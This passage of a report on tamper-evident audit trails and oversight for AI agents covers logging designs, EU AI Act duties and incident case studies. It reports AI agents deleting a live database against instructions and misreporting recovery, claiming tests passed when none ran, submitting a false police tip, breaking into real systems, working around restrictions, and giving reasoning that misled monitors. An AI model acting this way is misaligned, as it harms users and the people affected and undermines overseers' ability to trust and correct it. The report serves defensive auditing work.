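MAC stands for message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the key can compute. G is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only the key k(4). She can't recover k(2) from it, so she can't produce a valid tag for an altered entry 2. She can still write false entries from entry 4 on.

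An auditor who holds the first key can recalculate all the others and check every tag. But anyone with the first key can also forge the entire log. If the log is supposed to protect customers from the operator, the operator must not keep that key.

### Unaltered, complete, true and understandable

Cryptography mainly secures one of the four properties that an investigator needs:

| Property | How it can fail | What helps |
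|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Someone changes an entry later | A hash chain, with the newest hash kept elsewhere |
| Complete | An action never reaches the log | A second record from a system the agent must use |
| True | The log describes something that didn't happen | The same second record, and checks of the actual result |
| Understandable | A reader can't find or interpret the relevant entry | Consistent fields, and links between related entries |

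Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify false records. They altered a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, so that it falsified records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the hash chain check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

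Ordinary software can cause the same problem. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5. It accepted only one tool call at a time, and when the model sent several in one reply, it rejected them and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The records still looked complete, so a reader couldn't have told from them alone that anything was missing. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, so the problem may be uncommon in other harnesses.

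In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the audit trail. To address this, they kept a second record outside the harness, covering the messages between the harness and the model and the processes that ran. Software then compared the two records to find anything that appeared in only one of them.

| Who checked the record | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly suspected |
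|---|---|---|
| Most discriminating AI reader, harness's record only | 49% | 5% |
| Majority of three people, harness's record only | 37% | 10% |
| Software with a second record | 97% (64 of 66) | 0 of 84 |

The software and the readers worked on different sets of runs, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The software's true false-alarm rate could also be as high as 3.6%, because it was tested on only 84 unaltered records. But the gap between the software and the readers is very large, and the software detected 109 of 115 alterations in another set of records in five formats. More careful reading is unlikely to close the gap, because a reader with only one account has nothing to compare it with. Giving AI readers the second record didn't help them identify what had gone wrong in a run, so software should do the comparison.

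### Who should write the record

An engineering team can often use a system it already has as the second writer. A repository server records merges, a mail gateway records deliveries, and a bank records payments. If these systems hold the passwords and the agent doesn't, the agent has to go through them and leave an entry. If it can also reach the database by an unmonitored route, both its own log and these systems' logs may be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's guarantees, because it can't record actions that bypass it.

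A second record can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Nobody can tell which of these happened unless the gateway also records which program sent each message.

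More generally, Zhao proves that records can't settle a claim if two possible histories would leave identical records and the claim is true in only one of them. A sent email missing from a complete list of approvals would disprove the claim that a person approves every email. Supporting that claim requires records that would have revealed any unapproved email, which the agent's own log can't provide.

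An accurate entry can also mislead. If a tool wrongly returns "success", the entry will correctly record that result. Automated comparisons of work reports with traces are affected by these errors and by any gaps in the trace.

### Three designs and what they cost

The design by Ojewale and colleagues is the broadest of the three, covering a model from its training data through to deployment and incident response. Every event has the same core fields, including the time, the responsible person or program, the model and the deployment. An organisation can add rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment. The researchers built a small software library that records events in a hash chain, but they did not measure its overhead or test whether it helped investigators. The design has no separate core fields for an agent's tools and parameters, so a company would have to define those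 within the general "details" field.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how errors spread. Its example is a metal 3D-printing system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings, and an agent chooses the settings for the next layer. One bad choice can affect the rest of a print with thousands of layers.

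PROV-AGENT links every choice to the prompt, model, response and data behind it, and to the later steps that used it. It extends W3C PROV, a standard way of describing where data came from. The researchers demonstrated five kinds of query on a workflow that imitated the printing system, such as tracing a bad decision back to its source and forward to the layers it affected. They gave no figures for cost or for errors found. The queries about errors start from a decision that someone already suspects, so the links are most useful after a flag or a customer complaint has identified one.

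Agent Flight Recorder has the most detailed measurements. Bindschaedler and colleagues added its protections one at a time and tampered with logs of 10,000 made-up events:

| Version | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Rebuilt histories detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
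| Chain with sealed batches | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| Sealed batches with outside copies of the hashes | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, so full protection added about 0.03 seconds and 240 kilobytes per 1,000 events. Every 100 events, the recorder also took about 30 milliseconds to seal and sign a batch. Long files and tool outputs would take more storage, but the protection itself adds negligible time and storage for most agents.

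The hash chain missed one in ten edits and one in ten deletions because they affected the last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. Sealing entries in batches solved this. Only an outside copy exposed a rebuilt history, as in the three-entry example. The perfect scores mostly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly, and don't measure whether it would record everything a real agent did.

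Publishing the hashes on a blockchain is optional. The researchers estimate that publishing one hash per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, this leaves at most the last 100 seconds of events unprotected by a published hash. Publishing ten times as often cuts that to ten seconds but costs ten times as much. Blockchain prices fluctuate. The expense makes sense mainly when companies that may end up in a dispute can't agree on a third party to hold the hashes.

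The structured fields may matter more in everyday use, because people find traces hard to read. In a simulated attack on an agent, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the dedicated field returned just the correct entry. Plain text search is easy to beat, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves, but the result illustrates why an investigator would want separate fields instead of one long description.

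### Several agents, several logs

Investigations get harder when work passes between agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions the "problem of many hands", in which so many participants contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is accountable. Each agent may also have its own log, clock and naming system.

Suppose the engineer's agent asks a supplier's agent to test the login patch, and the supplier's agent reports that it passed. To check this, she needs an identifier that appears in both logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and put a hash of the original request in the supplier's entry, along with a signed statement of what the supplier's agent may do. The hash also shows that the request came before the entry, even if the companies' clocks disagree, because the supplier couldn't have included it before the request existed.

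A missing link between records can make it impossible to tell whether an action was approved. Zhao gives the example of an email whose log entry has no identifier, sent during an hour for which the authorization server lost its records. An auditor would be wrong either to report a violation or to count the email as approved, but should report the lost log as a separate failure.

Companies may also refuse to share complete logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest publishing a signed reference instead, containing an entry's location, its hash and a few harmless details such as the model version. An outsider can then confirm that the supplier's record exists and hasn't changed, but can't judge the quality of the tests it describes. If the supplier deletes the record, the reference proves only that it once existed.

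Within a single company, the difficulty with audit trails is mostly engineering. The trail has to include the tool calls of any subagents, or it will miss their work.

### Records that someone has to delete

The prompts, files and email addresses that make a trail useful are often personal or confidential. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording descriptions instead of full text where possible, limiting access to the trail and logging who uses it. They also warn against using the logs to surveil workers.

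Deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. The usual solution is to chain only a hash of the content and store the content separately in encrypted form. aiAuthZ clears the encrypted content after a set period but keeps a record that each decision was made and what its outcome was, so the chain still verifies. The system should add a random secret to short pieces of data, such as phone numbers, before hashing them. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could work out the phone number by trying every possible one.

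Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive three keys and read nothing else. However, the keys in a batch all come from one batch key, and anyone who has it can read the whole batch. To erase one event permanently, the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law.

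Erasure also removes evidence. Afterwards, the trail may prove that someone approved an email and that the agent sent it, but nobody can check whether it had the right attachment. Before a company decides how long to keep the content, it therefore has to estimate how long it might take to discover a silent failure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes its main logging and oversight duties on high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. As adopted in 2024, the main provisions are:

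| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months |
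| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the old and new dates:

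| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as job screening and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that repairs an ordinary company's login page probably wouldn't.

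Article 12 of the Act requires systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and the events should help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. For other systems, as Zhao notes, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log written entirely by the agent's own harness might therefore comply.

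Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. In late September 2026, a European standard on AI logging was awaiting approval, and an international one was at the final-draft stage.

The six-month minimum may also be too short for some silent failures. If customers discover a wrong figure in an agent's report after a year, the log may already be gone. A company must also keep only the logs "under its control", and one that rents an agent over the internet may hold few of them. It should make sure before signing a contract that it can get the rest.

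### Evidence that oversight catches errors

None of the four articles requires a company to show how many errors its overseers catch. Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to do, and Article 26 covers who they are and what support they have. A company could meet both with well-trained reviewers who miss most silent failures. As Zhao points out, a log of confirmations isn't evidence that reviewers understood the system's limits or were aware of automation bias.

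Article 9, on risk management, is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring a test of how well reviewers perform. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. A provider could include the reviewers in such a test and count the errors they find, but the article doesn't prescribe this. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but this rule doesn't specify how well they have to perform.

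More detailed guidance on agents came out of an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The guidance is voluntary and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. It recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls, parameters, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected, and let users inspect what an agent did for them. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts based on them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their audit trails consistent.

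The guidance treats legibility, meaning that people can understand an agent's decisions, as a separate principle from auditability. Similarly, an unaltered record is not necessarily an understandable one. The guidance includes reasoning, which conflicts with the design of Agent Flight Recorder, but it also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

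The guidance notes that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading, and it recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates good performance. But it doesn't recommend that organisations measure what share of failures their reviewers catch, which affects how well the agent appears to perform. If an agent fails on 10% of its tasks and reviewers catch 40% of those failures, its record will show a failure rate of 4%. The organisation might then give the agent more freedom because reviewers missed the other failures.

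An audit trail could hold the missing evidence with little extra work. Whenever the company gave a reviewer a task with a known fault, it would add one entry recording that it had done so and another recording whether the reviewer found the fault.

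## Incidents in which reports or records failed

People who deal with a real incident don't know in advance what went wrong, unlike researchers who plant faults in an experiment. The useful questions about each incident are what the agent reported, what the record showed, who noticed the problem and how long that took.

### The Replit database

Replit is a service whose agent builds and runs software from written requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it in what NDTV calls a 12-day coding experiment. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

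The agent then misinformed him about recovery. In posts from 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, and that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. He posted about the deletion and the recovery on the same day, so the false report didn't last long.

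Most of the false reports in the experiments made the work look better than it was, but this agent exaggerated the damage. Tom's Hardware reports that it said it had "destroyed months of work" and scored itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. Someone who believed this might have stopped looking for a backup. The agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking", which is weak evidence of why it deleted the data.

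A trace could show which command deleted the data, but not whether a backup existed, which depended on Replit's systems. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that covers "any database changes" but also refers to the user's "development environment". Lemkin might reasonably have doubted that the feature applied to a live database, and he could be sure only by trying it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable". He said users could restore a backup with one click, and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it protects the live data whatever the agent does or reports. One-click restore also helps,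 because the user no longer has to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

The mistake about recovery also appears in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. The entry refers to "permanent data loss", which Lemkin's follow-up post contradicts. It also says that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. Leo's Lightbulbs puts the number of fake accounts at about 4,000, but reports that a company spokesperson blamed hallucinations. An investigator choosing between these explanations would at least need to know whether the agent created the fake accounts before or after the deletion.

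### A test run with no tests

Lemkin could expose the false report by trying the rollback. A fault in vscode-cmake-tools, a Microsoft extension for building and testing programs in a code editor, gave users less reason to doubt the agent. In issue 4915 (2026) in the project's public tracker, a test name matched nothing, so no tests ran, but the tool returned success and the agent reported that all tests had passed.

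A test tool usually reports success if no test failed, even if no test ran. The agent drew a natural conclusion from a misleading reply. Nobody had altered the record, so a hash chain would have verified it. Of the four properties an investigator needs, the record lacked truth, because it accurately preserved the misleading reply.

The mistake can change the software engineer's decision. Suppose a patch has a 90% chance of being right before testing, and that every working patch passes the tests, as do 20% of faulty ones. A real pass raises the chance to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98%. That is above her 95% threshold, so she doesn't open the patch. If no tests ran, the pass would appear whether or not the patch worked, so the chance is still 90% and she should open it.

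Asking for an exception report or a confidence figure probably wouldn't help her. The agent has no reason to raise an exception after a success, and a pass would tend to increase its confidence. A second model that compared the work report with the trace might also accept the claim, unless the trace included the number of tests.

The number of tests run is therefore the most useful thing to add. The tool could return it and treat zero as an error. If the engineer can't change the tool, she can set a rule that flags any run with no tests, or with far fewer than the previous run. She can also run the same command on the old code, where a test for the login error should fail. If the command succeeds there too, its success on the patched code is not evidence that the patch fixed the error.

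### A false tip to the police

In the Philadelphia case, the record was accurate, but nobody noticed what it contained for ten weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a web tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

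According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. A supervisor would have wanted an exception report when a restriction blocked the task, but in those cases the agent carried on.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, which the model could use without a workaround. The model wrote a tip as a witness who recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the killer.

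According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not using forms in general. A false murder tip is arguably a destructive submission, but a monitor that looked only for the listed actions could easily have let it through.

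Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Both organisations had a record of the tip throughout, but the second record made no difference because nobody looked at either one. Once the police knew about the tip, they found it in the website's tip records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter kept investigators from following a false lead, but it also removed a chance to notice the tip earlier.

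### What the searches looked for

A company that runs millions of tests can't have people read every transcript, so what it finds depends on how it searches. Anthropic has described how it searched for an earlier and more serious group of incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review came after OpenAI disclosed similar events.

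| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First scan, reported on 30 July | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| Scan of a set that the first one missed | Not given | One more incident, from January |
| Wide search | About 481 million | The same four, and no others as severe |

The first scan covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. AI agents did the searching and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. At least six months had passed since the January incident, so a company that kept its logs only for the six months that the EU AI Act will normally require could already have deleted the evidence.

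The first stage of the wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. This is also supervision by exception, so reviewing a random sample of the other 98% would help measure how many incidents the first stage missed.

Anthropic published these results on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The wide search was for incidents at least as severe as the four break-ins, so it could have passed over the October cases, which Anthropic considers much less severe, even if it examined their transcripts.

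Other checks also had specific targets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitors that searched recent tests for models escaping their test environment and for mistakes in the environment's setup. It also describes a classifier that blocks a model in real time if the model aggressively probes the environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The model that sent the tip was supposed to be using live websites, and it filled in a form open to any visitor. Its access to the site was not unusual, so a monitor could have caught the tip only by judging the content of the message.

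### When the trace contains the agent's excuse

Reviewers can find the right transcript and still misinterpret it. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, it concluded that this reasoning was biased, since the models had considerable evidence that the systems were real. It also acknowledged that its July statements about the models' beliefs were too strong because they rested "solely on what Claude said it believed".

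Experiments helped change that assessment. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A closer reading of the original transcript could not have shown what the model would have done with different evidence.

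The same reasoning could mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that does not see the agent's explanations, as in the earlier version of auto mode, cannot be misled by them, but it can still misjudge the agent's actions.

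After the October review, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It could test the monitoring by having agents submit harmless false messages to websites it controls and counting how many the monitors flag.

### Why cases don't give a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and its details can show where to prevent it. For example, Microsoft can make an empty test run return an error without knowing how often agents mistype test names.

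Estimating how often a failure happens requires a count of the occasions when it could have happened, and the rate for the break-ins varies widely with the count used. The first three incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first scan. All four involved seven runs, or one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wide search. Neither figure estimates the risk in a cybersecurity test with an accidental internet connection, because most of the wide search's 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work, and the first scan missed some of the relevant ones.

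Published incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only the false reports that someone discovered. Lemkin had a striking story because he found out that the agent was wrong to say recovery was impossible. A user who believed the agent would have rebuilt the database and never known that the report was false. If an agent reports that tests passed when it ran none, and the code happens to work, there may be no complaint. If the code fails later, the team may record an ordinary bug without checking whether the tests ran. Random samples of ordinary sessions, such as the one in which 37% of work reports contained an unfaithful claim, are much better evidence of how common false reports are.

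Researchers can measure a rate for a particular situation by recreating it. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those percentages come from a test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, so they don't apply to everyday coding.

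The zero-tests fault would be easier to measure in ordinary work. An engineering team could search its stored traces for test commands, count those that ran no tests, and check how many of those the agent reported as passes. This would work only if the traces recorded how many tests ran.
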